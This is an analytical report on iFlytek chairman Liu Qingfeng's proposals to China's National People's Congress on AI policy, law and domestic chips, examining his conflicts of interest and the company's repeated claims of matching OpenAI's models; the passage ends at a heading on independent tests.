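# Liu Qingfeng's public statements and National People's Congress proposals on AI

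## Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek and what a deputy's proposal can do

Liu Qingfeng founded and chairs iFlytek (科大讯飞), an AI company best known for speech recognition and translation. He is also a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. He brings written proposals to the Two Sessions, the concurrent meetings each March of the full NPC and a political advisory body called the CPPCC. In recent years these proposals have asked for a national plan for general-purpose AI, AI legislation, state support for models trained on Chinese chips, and protection for workers displaced by AI. iFlytek launched its own family of large language models, Spark, in May 2023, and Liu has repeatedly claimed that Spark has caught up with OpenAI's models. iFlytek sells a good deal of its AI to the state, which Liu is also asking for an AI policy.

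Liu holds a doctorate in signal and information processing from the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, where iFlytek is based. He started the company in 1999, and its shares began trading in Shenzhen in 2008. His biography in iFlytek's 2025 annual report, *2025年年度报告* (科大讯飞, 2026), lists him as a deputy to the 10th through 14th Congresses. A term lasts five years under the Deputies Law, as last amended (重庆日报, 2025). The 10th Congress first met in March 2003, so Liu became a deputy at about 30, twenty years before Spark existed. His current term, the fifth, runs until early 2028.

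### The company

iFlytek took in 27.1 billion yuan in 2025 and made a net profit of 839 million. Government grants worth 636 million yuan appear among the items that accountants treat as non-recurring, and without those items the profit comes to 264 million. The company sells learning tablets to parents, and marking machines and AI blackboards to schools. It supplies a diagnosis assistant to rural and neighbourhood clinics, case-handling software to courts and prosecutors, and language models to state-owned firms. China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator, owns about 10% of the shares and bought 1.13 billion yuan of iFlytek's products in 2025. Liu personally owns only about 5.5%, but 科大讯飞's annual report names him as the "actual controller": he also votes the shares of several colleagues and acts in concert with his old university's asset-management company.

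iFlytek's dependence on public customers is clearest when Liu promotes the company. In an interview for China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), published in October, he said iFlytek had built some 70% of the country's AI-powered smart education demonstration zones and accounted for more than 90% of the AI applications for primary care in 800 counties and districts. According to the annual report, published six months earlier, the company was taking part in 13 of 20 national education zones (65%) and held over 80% of the primary care market. The shares may have grown, or Liu may have counted differently. Both sets of figures come from the company, and in both the customers are mostly schools, clinics and the governments that fund them.

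### The Entity List

On 9 October 2019 the US government put iFlytek on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports of US technology need a licence. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), covered 28 entities. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where most Uighurs live, and eight were companies, including iFlytek, the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition firms Megvii and SenseTime. The US committee that decides on listings found that the police bodies were acting contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were enabling them. It tied all 28 to human rights abuses against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, who it said faced repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-tech surveillance.

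The legal threshold was "reasonable cause to believe", and the committee could decide by majority vote. The rule doesn't describe what iFlytek specifically did, so readers can't judge the case against the company from that document alone. Under the rule, anyone who wants to send iFlytek an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, and outside a few narrow categories the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes it will deny the application.

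iFlytek said at the time that it expected no significant impact, had plans ready and would appeal to the US departments concerned, as Yicai Global's *Hikvision, iFlytek and Other Sanctioned Chinese Firms Protest US Trade Ban* reported. In a filing quoted in China Daily's *Blacklisting of Chinese tech companies slammed*, the company added that it had developed most of its core technology at home. Liu was more combative in a letter to employees that soon circulated online. "No power can stop us", he wrote, in the translation given in CSET's *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives*. On the accusation itself he said little. Goh, Sun and Ruwitch (2019), in *After U.S. blacklisting, iFlytek chief says firm will stick to law*, have him telling Reuters that iFlytek had strong internal controls and would not infringe on privacy or human rights. Asked whether it had many US suppliers,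 he replied: "Not many."

Liu himself had qualified that answer some weeks earlier. According to China Services Info's *iFlytek banking on third-party developers for platform growth*, he said the company had stocked up on US chips and was working with Chinese suppliers on replacements, which suggests it had some exposure. A year later he still described the effect as small, though Global Times' *iFlyTek largely unaffected by US blacklisting* mentions Qualcomm communications modules among the parts iFlytek used.

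By 2026 iFlytek was describing the sanctions differently. In the company's annual report, management writes that the United States has listed iFlytek twice, that the company withstood "extreme pressure", and that the experience gave it a head start in building models without foreign technology. Management also claims that Spark is the only mainstream Chinese general-purpose model trained entirely on Chinese computing power, defining "mainstream" as in the national top ten by either app downloads or share of public tenders. The sanctions left iFlytek with a commercial reason to want the Chinese state to favour Chinese chips, which is important context for Liu's proposals on computing power.

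### How a suggestion travels

As far as the public record shows, nearly everything Liu has put to the Congress on AI is a deputy's suggestion (建议), a written proposal that one deputy can submit alone at any time of year. Deputies submitted 9,160 suggestions at the March 2025 session and another 150 between sessions, according to the NPC Standing Committee's *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026). That is an average of just over three for each of the 2,878 deputies.

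After the session, officials review the suggestions and assign each to the body with the power to act on it, usually a ministry. China Daily's *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (2025) reports that 211 organisations received suggestions that year. The Deputies Affairs Commission, which the Standing Committee created in 2023, coordinates the process, according to China Daily's *How are deputies' suggestions handled?* (2026). When a suggestion involves several ministries, one leads and the others assist.

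The Deputies Law then gives the responsible body three months from assignment to answer the deputy, or six if the matter is broad or difficult. In December the Standing Committee reviews a report on how the year's proposals were handled, such as the one described in China Daily's *Govt departments work with NPC deputies to promote whole-process people's democracy* (2025). Ministries post some replies on their websites, but many never become public, and outsiders then learn what the ministry thought only if the deputy tells them.

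A few suggestions get better treatment. For 2025 the Standing Committee's leaders picked 23 priority suggestions, about one in 400, sent them to 20 lead organisations and had ten of the legislature's special committees supervise the work. One came from Wu Meifang, a deputy from Anhui, who asked prosecutors to do more to prevent youth crime. The Supreme People's Procuratorate led the work on it, with help from the internet regulator, the education and public security ministries and the Communist Youth League, according to 倪's *从代表建议“办理”到系统施策“治理”*. Wu says in 谢's *全国人大代表建议办理,“金点子”何以“落地有声”?* that prosecutors contacted her several times within three months. Over more than eight years she had submitted 34 suggestions or bills. She received a reply to every one, and "some" led to action.

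Officials chose Wu's case as a model of good handling, so it is close to the best a deputy can expect. 倪 credits Wu's suggestion with a part in the fall in youth prosecutions in 2025, but the same ministries were already working on youth crime, and the figures don't separate the two causes. The same problem will recur with Liu, because when a policy follows a deputy's suggestion, the suggestion may have helped or the policy may already have been on its way.

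The official success rate doesn't settle this either. The NPC Standing Committee reports that all 9,310 suggestions received replies, and that 75.4% of the issues they raised have been resolved or are due to be resolved later. That percentage can include both rules a ministry has changed and rules it has only promised to look at in the coming years.

### Suggestion or bill

A deputies' bill (议案), by contrast, asks the legislature itself to act, typically by passing or amending a law, and needs the backing of a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies. The March 2025 session produced 269. Special committees review the bills and report on them, and some contribute to lawmaking. Of the legislative items in that year's bills, 27 had reached review or adoption by March 2026, and another 50 were in the legislature's annual or five-year plans.

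English-language sources blur the distinction between bills and suggestions. The Standing Committee's own English report calls bills "proposals", which is also what newspapers call suggestions. Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (March 2024) says Liu put forward a "motion" for a national plan for artificial general intelligence, a term that in his proposals mostly means general-purpose large models. A reader could easily take the "motion" for a bill before the Chinese parliament.

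It almost certainly wasn't one. The article names Liu alone, with no delegation or co-signers, and mentions no text for the Congress to vote on. He wanted a plan that the state would draw up and carry out, along with funding and local government support, and those are jobs for ministries. The article makes a similar mistake further down, where it says Liu "vowed to ramp up support" for research on Chinese models through special state projects. A deputy can only ask for such support, though the government has to answer him.

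### Reading a chairman's proposals

Liu's proposals often match iFlytek's products. *IFLYTEK Chairman Proposes to Optimize Educational and Medical Services with AI* (Zhang, 2022) summarises his 2022 request that the education ministry work with leading companies on standards for new classroom and study devices, and that public budgets, schools and households pay for them. iFlytek makes such devices. He also held up Anhui province as a model for sharing medical scans between hospitals, using a platform that iFlytek's health subsidiary built. In a 2026 interview, *AI将成为全民智能助手* (郑 and 杨, 2026), he proposed adding AI services to the state's basic public health package. The overlap was closest in 2025, when, according to China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025), Liu asked for special financial support for companies that train large language models on Chinese chips, and for state-owned enterprises to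 give priority to buying those models. If iFlytek is right that its Spark model is the only mainstream one trained this way, iFlytek would be the obvious beneficiary of that preference.

This doesn't make the proposals bad or insincere. Someone who has spent a quarter of a century on speech technology will see uses for it, and the NPC Standing Committee praises deputies for bringing their professional expertise. But a sincere expert and a lobbyist would produce much the same list, so it is more informative to ask who else could supply what Liu wants the state to buy, and whether any of his proposals would cost iFlytek money.

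A seat in the NPC appears to benefit a deputy's company financially. Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament*, found that more than 500 NPC deputies were chief executives, and studied firms with a seat in the 11th Congress, from 2008 to 2012. Because these firms may have been unusual to begin with, he used entropy balancing, which weights the comparison firms so that as a group they match the firms with seats on financial characteristics from before 2008. He then tracked both groups with a fixed-effects analysis, which removes stable differences between firms. He estimated that a seat added about 1.5 percentage points a year to stock returns and 3 to 4 points to operating profit margin. Truex attributes the gain mainly to a "reputation boost", meaning that outsiders think better of a firm whose boss sits in the legislature, and not necessarily to formal influence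 over policy.

That last finding matters for Liu because it suggests a seat can benefit a company even if ministries ignore every suggestion the deputy makes. But the averages are not a reliable guide to iFlytek. Weighting can balance only the characteristics a researcher measures, and the Party may pick executives whose firms are about to do well for reasons that don't appear on a balance sheet. Liu has also been a deputy since before iFlytek's shares began trading in 2008, so there is no period of trading without a seat to compare against. iFlytek's operating profit in 2025 was about 2% of revenue, so subtracting the average effect of 3 to 4 points would imply that the company would lose money without Liu's seat, which nobody has shown.

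The other difficulty is that most of what the public knows of Liu's suggestions comes from iFlytek or from press summaries. The Standing Committee's report gives totals but doesn't list who suggested what. The 2024 Global Times article is based on a document that iFlytek sent to the paper, and the 2026 proposals above come from an interview. 中国科大报 (2022) gives a fuller account for 2022, but it is the newspaper of the university where Liu studied and is a part-time professor, and the university's asset company is his ally among the shareholders.

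Zhang's English summary of Liu's 2022 suggestions covers the study devices, the medical scans and care for the elderly, but does not mention Pishan County, in Xinjiang. The university paper lists eight suggestions. In one, Liu asks for AI to help strengthen a shared sense of Chinese nationhood, and cites as his example an iFlytek education project, built around teaching the national language, in 266 schools and kindergartens in Pishan. The project dates from 2020, after the US listing, so it was not part of the grounds for the listing, but a foreign reader would surely want to know that Liu was recommending the company's work there to the legislature.

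## Proposals for a national AI plan, AI law and Chinese computing power

Between 2022 and 2026, Liu's suggestions on AI shifted from devices for schools and clinics to the underlying models and chips, and then to AI's effects on jobs.

| Year | Main proposals | What Liu wanted from the state |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI devices in schools; companion robots for the elderly; sharing of medical scans | Standards, and public money for devices |
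| 2023 | Faster work on large language models | Support for research led by big companies |
| 2024 | A national AGI development plan | Five years of funding, local bonds, shared data, faster lawmaking |
| 2025 | Models trained on Chinese chips; hallucination; displaced workers | For the models, subsidies and preference from state firms |
| 2026 | A safety net for displaced workers; AI family doctors; rare diseases; AI education; one-person companies | For health, entry rules and public funding; for one-person companies, subsidised computing and software |

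### A national plan for general-purpose AI

In March 2023, two months before iFlytek launched Spark, Liu called for faster development of large language models. Ma (2023) reports in *NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward China's large language models* that he conceded there was still "a significant gap" between Chinese models and ChatGPT. He wanted leading companies to head research partnerships with universities, and he wanted schools and hospitals to use the results. Ma mentions no budget, deadline or responsible ministry.

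Liu's 2024 suggestion was much closer to a programme. He wanted a further plan for AGI that would build on China's 2017 national AI plan, published years before ChatGPT, and fix its weaknesses. According to China Trade News (2024), which gives the fullest account, the state would fund computing power, data and algorithms for general-purpose models through special projects for five years, and local governments could issue special-purpose bonds to build computing centres. The state would encourage state-owned firms to use Chinese models first. In sensitive and strategic fields, it would allow only models that are "independently controllable" (自主可控), by which Liu means not reliant on foreign suppliers.

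Liu also asked for a national training data platform that would pool public records, electronic books, audio and video. National laboratories and leading companies would get to use it first, and cheaply. He complained that some developers game the rankings of models, and proposed that national institutions and leading companies write trustworthy tests together. His other proposals included basic research into how large models acquire new abilities, AI courses for scientists, and a fund for multilingual models in countries that belong to the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Under this scheme, leading companies, presumably including iFlytek, would have early access to the state's data, help to write the tests and sell to state firms.

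*Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (Ma, 2024) quotes Liu on the plan's aim: "We must concentrate national resources to catch up rapidly". The iFlytek document behind Global Times' article names the United States as the country to catch up with. But Liu gave neither a measure of the gap nor a date for closing it, so it would be hard to tell whether such a plan had worked.

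Premier Li Qiang announced a major AI policy in the Government Work Report on 5 March 2024, though not under Liu's title. The "AI Plus" initiative aims to spread AI through the rest of the economy. iFlytek sent Liu's proposal to Global Times the same day, so it is unlikely to have inspired the announcement. Liu's proposal already used the phrase "AI Plus".

The State Council, China's cabinet, followed with a detailed AI Plus plan in August 2025. IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law* lists the plan's priorities as science and technology, industry, consumer services, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Liu's plan also included much of this, such as AI for scientific research and projects abroad. But he put more emphasis on the underlying general-purpose models, while the priorities of AI Plus are fields in which people will use AI. Liu called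 these models the "main battlefield" and wanted sustained state funding for them.

No ministry appears to have published a reply that connects Liu's suggestion with AI Plus, and officials could have found most of Liu's ideas in other people's proposals. South China Morning Post's *‘Two sessions’ 2024* (2024) describes several similar calls from that year's meetings. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a research academy backed by the industry ministry, wanted a unified national market for computing power. Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted the state to coordinate work on a "sovereign LLM", and Cao Peng of the online retailer JD.com wanted Chinese-made AI chips as a way around US export controls.

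Liu doesn't seem to claim authorship. When the 2026 Government Work Report introduced the goal of a "smart economy", he praised its "very clear guidance" on applying AI Plus commercially (Ma, 2026, *Smart economy gateway to immense potential*).

### What Liu asked to have legislated

Liu's clearest request for AI legislation is an item in the 2024 plan asking the authorities to speed up the drafting and deliberation of laws and regulations on AGI technology. According to China Trade News, he didn't specify one comprehensive AI law or say what the rules should contain, such as who is liable when a model causes harm or whether developers need a licence. This makes it very hard to judge whether any AI law China passes would meet his request.

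None of his other requests from these years was for a general law. The ethics item in the 2024 plan was a request for research projects. The tests for large models and the 2022 standards for classroom devices are technical standards, which don't need a legislative vote. In 2026 Liu asked for binding rules, but only for one sector. According to 郑 and 杨, he wanted entry standards for "AI family doctors" and health assistants used in basic public health, with requirements on data security and accuracy, continuous monitoring of results, and clear responsibility when something goes wrong. A health ministry could probably write most of these rules itself.

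Other delegates made more specific proposals than Liu. Lou Xiangping, who runs China Mobile's Henan branch, proposed in 2024 that chatbot providers be held responsible for mishaps, the South China Morning Post reported. Deputies have also repeatedly submitted bills for an AI law, a stronger instrument than the one Liu used. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* lists the AI law among the recurring proposals on which the legislature's committees had given no meaningful update.

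As of early November 2026, China had no national AI law, although officials had promised for much of the year to move quickly. In March, the NPC Standing Committee listed dozens of laws it planned to write or revise in 2026, but for AI it promised only to strengthen "legislative research". The justice minister, He Rong, used similar language a few days later, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026).

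The State Council went a little further in the preface to its legislative plan, published in May, where it promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But the plan lists 14 draft laws for submission to the legislature and 28 more in preparation, and none is an AI law. A catch-all clause for projects assigned by the Party leadership leaves some room to add one. The NPC Standing Committee's agenda for the year, as summarised in Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), doesn't mention one either.

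Later that month a vice minister of justice put comprehensive AI legislation on the ministry's agenda, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026). In July the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up the "AI Law", according to IT之家's *国家发改委* (2026). The promise came up again around an NDRC briefing on 3 November, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China had no unified AI statute. On 6 November the Standing Committee ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others. The AI item it approved was a treaty to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

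The delay in passing a comprehensive AI law is partly deliberate. The legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin explain in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) that China regulates particular uses first and will move to a comprehensive law "once the necessary conditions are in place". Meanwhile, cities and provinces are drafting their own AI rules, which 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes as exploratory work for later safety regulation. On this view, Liu's 2024 call for speed went against a deliberate policy of waiting, or at least of making narrower rules first.

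### The case for training on Chinese chips

Liu's argument on computing power is the most developed of the three. Put together from his 2025 suggestion and a long interview in October 2026, it runs roughly like this:

1. Foreign governments can cut China off from foreign chips.
2. A model is under Chinese control only if its developers trained it on Chinese chips.
3. Companies left to themselves won't pay for the switch.
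4. So the state should fund it, and state-owned firms should buy the resulting models.

iFlytek has been on the Entity List since 2019, so Liu hardly needs to argue that supplies can stop. In 2025 he compared building an AI industry without domestic chips to "building a skyscraper on someone else's foundation", according to Ma (2025), in *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour*.

Developers train a model on data, which takes enormous computing power, and then run the finished model to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Many Chinese companies use domestic chips only for inference. In National Business Daily's *暂不必担忧模型的失控，更迫切的问题就在眼前* (2026), Liu makes the more debatable claim that this isn't enough, and that only a model trained on Chinese computing power is truly independent and safe to export. He says "full-stack independent control" has four layers. The chips must support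 training as well as inference. The company must control its algorithms and be able to keep improving them. It must gather and clean its own data rather than merely distil the outputs of other people's models. It must also be able to build hardware and software together for particular industries.

But a company that trained its model on Nvidia chips and runs it on Huawei's could keep serving customers through a chip embargo, though it might lose the ability to train a successor. That is a serious loss when models go out of date within months, so I think Liu's point holds in the weaker form that domestic training protects the next model more than the current one. The four layers also leave out the machines and memory needed to make the chips, which a foreign government could restrict too.

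iFlytek's own sales pitch is more flexible than Liu's principle. To overseas developers the company offers a system that can train on both Nvidia's and Chinese platforms, as Liu told China Daily in the same month.

Liu's description of the delays implies that the market won't pay, though he doesn't quite say so. He told National Business Daily that a complex mathematical task that takes a month to verify on Nvidia chips may take half a year to get 80% done on Chinese ones. At an even pace, the whole task would take seven and a half months, but it could take longer because the last part of a technical job is rarely the quickest. Liu blames weaker chips, particularly the speed at which they move data in and out of memory, and a shortage of shared training tools, which he had also complained about in 2025.

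This is only one example, and Liu has a reason to make the burden look heavy because he wants the state to share it. But the admission is also awkward for him, as chairman of a company that sells Chinese-trained models, so I am inclined to believe the direction of his claim, if not the exact ratio.

If the cost is anything like that, few companies with access to Nvidia chips would volunteer to switch. There is a respectable economic case for public funding, because the first company to get training working on a new chip has to fix problems and write tools that later companies can reuse, and it can't charge them for most of the benefit. The best remedy would be to fund open training software that any company can use. Liu's 2025 suggestion partly addresses this problem, because he asked for financial support for chip developers and for companies training on domestic chips. Telling state firms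 to favour models trained on those chips is harder to justify on the same grounds, because it would reward whoever switched first, whether or not they shared anything they learned.

DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI labs, is a partial counterexample to the idea that companies won't switch to Chinese chips by themselves. It has said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek also released its inference code, the kind of shared resource that Liu says is missing. But because all of this concerns inference, DeepSeek has not shown independence by Liu's standard, or that private companies will bear the much higher cost of training on Chinese chips.

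Liu told National Business Daily that Chinese computing power would match the best in the world within two years, or by about October 2028. He added that quantum computing could multiply computing power thousands of times over if researchers combine it with today's training methods in three to five years. The quantum prediction is speculative, and his argument for subsidies doesn't depend on it.

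The two-year forecast is easier to check, provided it is clear whether it refers to chip performance or total computing capacity. In the interview Liu had just been discussing the performance of chips and the tools around them, and a Chinese chip might well match a foreign one by 2028. Matching total capacity would be harder. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger would have to grow almost fourfold each year to match that site in two years, even if Colossus 2 did not expand. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, a shortage that better design alone wouldn't fix. Huawei's best chips also use more power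 for the same work.

Liu's forecast is also in some tension with his request. If parity is two years away, a company could reasonably wait, and the state would be paying to speed up something that would soon happen anyway. Liu could answer that parity will come only if somebody pays for the early, inefficient work. That seems right to me, but it means the two-year forecast depends on his hopes for policy as much as on his expectations for the technology.

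### Schools, clinics and state buyers

iFlytek already leads in several of the markets where Liu wants the state to act. Besides its large shares of education zones and primary care, the company works in more than 20 of the 25 schools that Beijing chose in 2025 to pilot AI, Liu told China Daily in October 2026. He also said that iFlytek has the largest share among the state-owned firms run by the central government and supplies over 80% of the AI models used in China's energy sector.

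In 2022 Liu asked schools to adopt more of the new teaching and learning devices, and argued that they would help with "double reduction", the government's campaign to cut homework and private tutoring, according to China Daily. His proposal may be both useful advice and a request for customers. iFlytek supplies thousands of classrooms and knows what teachers struggle with, and software that spots what a pupil has misunderstood could plausibly replace some repetitive homework. But Liu made the proposal soon after the government had restricted the tutoring industry and left parents looking for alternatives. A school following his advice would not have to buy from iFlytek, however, because other companies can make tablets.

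Liu's suggestions on state procurement leave less room for competitors, and the terms changed between two of them. In 2024 he wanted state firms to give priority to Chinese models, including those of Alibaba, Baidu and iFlytek's other domestic rivals. The stricter test of independent control would apply only in sensitive and strategic fields. In 2025 he asked state firms to favour models developed on Chinese chips. By his account in Ma's report that year, Spark was the only publicly downloadable model that qualified.

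Liu can defend the change on security grounds, because he believes that only domestic training gives control. He may also have expected the preference to lead rivals to adopt Chinese chips, which would make iFlytek's advantage temporary. But proposing a preference that only his own company can satisfy is a clear conflict of interest for a deputy. Liu could easily have softened the proposal by suggesting that the preference begin only once several suppliers qualified, or that companies receiving it publish their training tools, but Ma reports no such condition.

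Liu's 2026 health proposals are harder to classify. One would add AI services to the basic public health package, bringing public money into a market that iFlytek dominates. Another would create a national project on rare diseases and support medical AI companies that have shown clinical results, working alongside hospitals and drug makers. iFlytek would probably be a candidate. The entry standards for AI family doctors might also protect iFlytek, because a company with most of the market can spread compliance costs over many more clinics than a newcomer can.

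Still, patients have good reason to want those standards, and iFlytek would have to meet them. Continuous monitoring could reveal that a widely used diagnosis assistant makes too many mistakes, and the company that supplies the most clinics would have the most to lose. If a regulator set the accuracy requirements without help from the leading suppliers, the proposal would be the clearest case of Liu supporting something that could cost iFlytek money.

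## Claims that iFlytek has caught up with OpenAI

Liu's case for state buyers preferring Chinese-trained models depends on those models being good enough to use. Since May 2023 he and iFlytek have repeatedly measured Spark against OpenAI's models, usually at a product launch. "Caught up" can mean at least four things:

- Spark gets the same scores as an OpenAI model on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that iFlytek chose.
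- Spark equals the OpenAI model in one language or field, such as Chinese or mathematics.
- Spark does as well in an independent blind test, in which outside graders mark answers without knowing which model wrote them.
- Spark equals the best model anyone can use on the day of the claim.

Most people who hear that a company has caught up with OpenAI will assume it means the last of these, which is the hardest to achieve because OpenAI keeps releasing models. The final column of the table gives the most each claim could establish if iFlytek's evidence is sound. "Multimodal" ability means handling images or sound as well as text.

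| Date | Spark model | OpenAI model | Claim | Evidence offered | Kind of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2023 | First release | ChatGPT | Ahead in three abilities in Chinese; will pass ChatGPT in Chinese and match it in English by 24 October | Live demonstration | One language |
| 24 Oct 2023 | 3.0 | GPT-3.5 | Ahead in six abilities in Chinese; about equal on 48 English tasks | Report by a state-affiliated institute; scores shown on stage | Chosen benchmarks |
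| 30 Jan 2024 | 3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Ahead in maths, language understanding and voice interaction; 91% of its level in multimodal understanding | Company scores, criteria unspecified | Certain fields |
| Apr 2024 | Spark's long-text functions | GPT-4 Turbo | 97% of its level on long texts; ahead in several specialist fields | No test named | Certain fields |
| 27 Jun 2024 | 4.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | Ahead in five areas; behind in coding and multimodal ability | First place on eight international test sets | Chosen benchmarks |
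| 24 Oct 2024 | 4.0 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Ahead in seven capabilities | "Back-to-back tests" on real data | Chosen benchmarks |
| 3 Mar 2025 | X1 | o1 | Comparable in maths; ahead in Chinese maths tasks | No test named | One field |
| 21 Apr 2025 | X1, upgraded | o1 | Equal in overall performance | Company post on WeChat | Chosen benchmarks |
| Sept 2025 | X1 | o3 | Rivals o3 | No test named | Chosen benchmarks |
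| 6 Nov 2025 | X1.5 | GPT-5 | 95% of GPT-5's level | No test named | None: short of parity |
| Feb 2026 | X2 | None named | On par with the world's top models | No test named | Best available, but unproven |
| 22 Oct 2026 | X2.6 | None named | Several indicators at a leading international level | Public benchmarks | Chosen benchmarks |

### The October 2023 deadline

At Spark's launch, Liu said, "We aim to exceed ChatGPT's capabilities in Chinese language by October 24", according to Zhao's *China's iFLYTEK unveils AI model, vows to excel ChatGPT by October* (2023). He said that in Chinese, Spark was already ahead in text generation, factual questions and mathematics, and he had it assess a pupil's essay on stage. The target was ChatGPT's "current level", according to TechNode's *iFlytek unveils large language model, claims it outperforms ChatGPT* (2023), so OpenAI's progress over the next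 five months wouldn't count. A few days later, iFlytek promised investors that "scientific, systematic" testing would show whether it had succeeded, according to 格隆匯's *科大訊飛(002230.SZ)星火大模型後續里程碑目標* (2023).

The promise had a second loophole, because ChatGPT ran on two models that spring. Free users got GPT-3.5, while subscribers could use the much stronger GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. When Liu declared success on the appointed day, he compared Spark with GPT-3.5, as Cao reported in *iFlytek says its large language model outperforms ChatGPT in Chinese*. On the English tasks, Spark 3.0 scored 85.1% and ChatGPT 84.3%, according to Huawei Central's *iFlytek and Huawei announced large-scale model to benchmark against GPT4*.

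Liu's main evidence was a report by the Guoyan Institute of Economic Research, which is affiliated with a State Council research centre, according to China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* (2023). The report was better evidence than a company's own tests, although an institute close to the government may not be a neutral judge of a Chinese model. Liu kept his promise in its narrow form, but he also told the audience that Chinese models still had a "real gap" with GPT-4, so by his own account Spark had not caught up with OpenAI's best model.

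### GPT-4 Turbo and the length of the lag

Liu's next target was GPT-4 Turbo. In January 2024, iFlytek said Spark 3.5 was already ahead of it in three areas, according to Gong's *iFlytek's upgraded AI model 'better than GPT-4 Turbo' in 3 areas* (2024). TechNode's *iFlytek claims the latest version of its AI model is as powerful* (2024) noted that the company didn't specify its judging criteria. Accounts of the launch also differ. TechNode reported that Spark reached 91% of GPT-4 Turbo's level in multimodal understanding, while Live Science's *New Chinese AI model 'better than industry leader' in key metrics* reported that it was slightly ahead on multimodal tasks and also ahead in coding.

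By April, Liu was claiming that Spark had reached 97% of the level of GPT-4 Turbo's newest version on long texts, according to Pandaily's *iFlytek*. In June he launched Spark 4.0, which iFlytek said trailed GPT-4 Turbo in coding and multimodal ability, as Dong (2024) reported in *iFlytek chairman touts latest AI Spark 4.0 model as comparable to GPT-4*. If Live Science was right about January, a newer Spark had fallen behind in the same two areas. The press may have misreported the earlier claim, or OpenAI's update may have improved GPT-4 Turbo. Outsiders can't tell which without the test questions and scores.

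In June, Liu claimed a lead in areas including language comprehension, logical reasoning, mathematics and factual questions, according to Caixin Global's *Iflytek Challenges OpenAI With New Version* (2024). *iFlytek unveils upgraded LLM that 'outperforms GPT-4 Turbo'* (Ma, 2024) adds text generation and reports that Spark came first on eight international benchmarks. Dong notes that Alibaba's Qwen-2 topped a separate ranking, of open models on Hugging Face, on the same day.

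Even if every June comparison was accurate, Spark 4.0 had reached roughly the level OpenAI was at the previous autumn. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and Liu claimed on 27 June 2024, between seven and eight months later, that iFlytek had matched it. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-4o on 13 May, 45 days before Liu spoke. iFlytek knew this, since Pandaily reported before Spark 4.0's launch that the company was developing products to compete with GPT-4o.

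By the same measure, the October 2024 claim looks worse, although Spark had improved. China Daily (2025) reports that Spark 4.0 Turbo beat GPT-4 Turbo across seven capabilities, especially in generating code. But by then GPT-4 Turbo was almost a year old, and OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers).

Liu was more candid about the gap with OpenAI than the headlines suggest. At the June launch, he predicted that it would "widen again", possibly to more than a year, once OpenAI released GPT-5, because that model would be larger and trained for longer on more data.

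### Reasoning models

iFlytek's answer to o1 was Spark X1. In March 2025 the company said X1 was comparable with o1 in mathematics, though it had only 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1, according to datayuan, in *iFlytek completed the X1 upgrade*. A small model that matches a much larger one is a real achievement, because it costs less to run.

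In April, iFlytek widened the claim to "overall performance" in a WeChat post, as The Star's *No need for Nvidia* (2025) reported. The post came about four and a half months after the full release of o1, so if iFlytek's claims were right, the lag was shrinking. But OpenAI had released o1's successor, o3, five days before the post. By September, China Innovation Watch's *iFlytek's AI tutor doubled revenue in six months* (2025) was describing X1 as a rival to o3, but OpenAI had by then released GPT-5.

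iFlytek didn't claim full parity with GPT-5. It put Spark X1.5 at 95% of GPT-5's level, according to KrASIA's *iFlytek unveils Spark X1.5 model*, which mentions the figure alongside the model's support for more than 130 languages. It may therefore describe multilingual ability only.

In 2026 iFlytek stopped naming OpenAI or its models in its launch claims. In February the company said Spark X2 was on par with the world's top models, according to TMTPost's *iChina's Flytek Launches Spark X2 Large Model*. In October Liu said the largest X2.6 model could 对标 the advanced international level, as quoted in Jiemian's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”* (2026). The verb can mean either to match something or only to be measured against it. Liu was more specific about a small version of X2.6 that runs on devices such as laptops or robots. He said that this version, with 4 billion parameters, beat several models with 9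 billion. That claim is useful to buyers of small models but has little to do with catching up with OpenAI.

### What independent tests found

Independent evidence is thin, and most of it covers either a newer Spark model or a direct comparison with OpenAI, rarely both.

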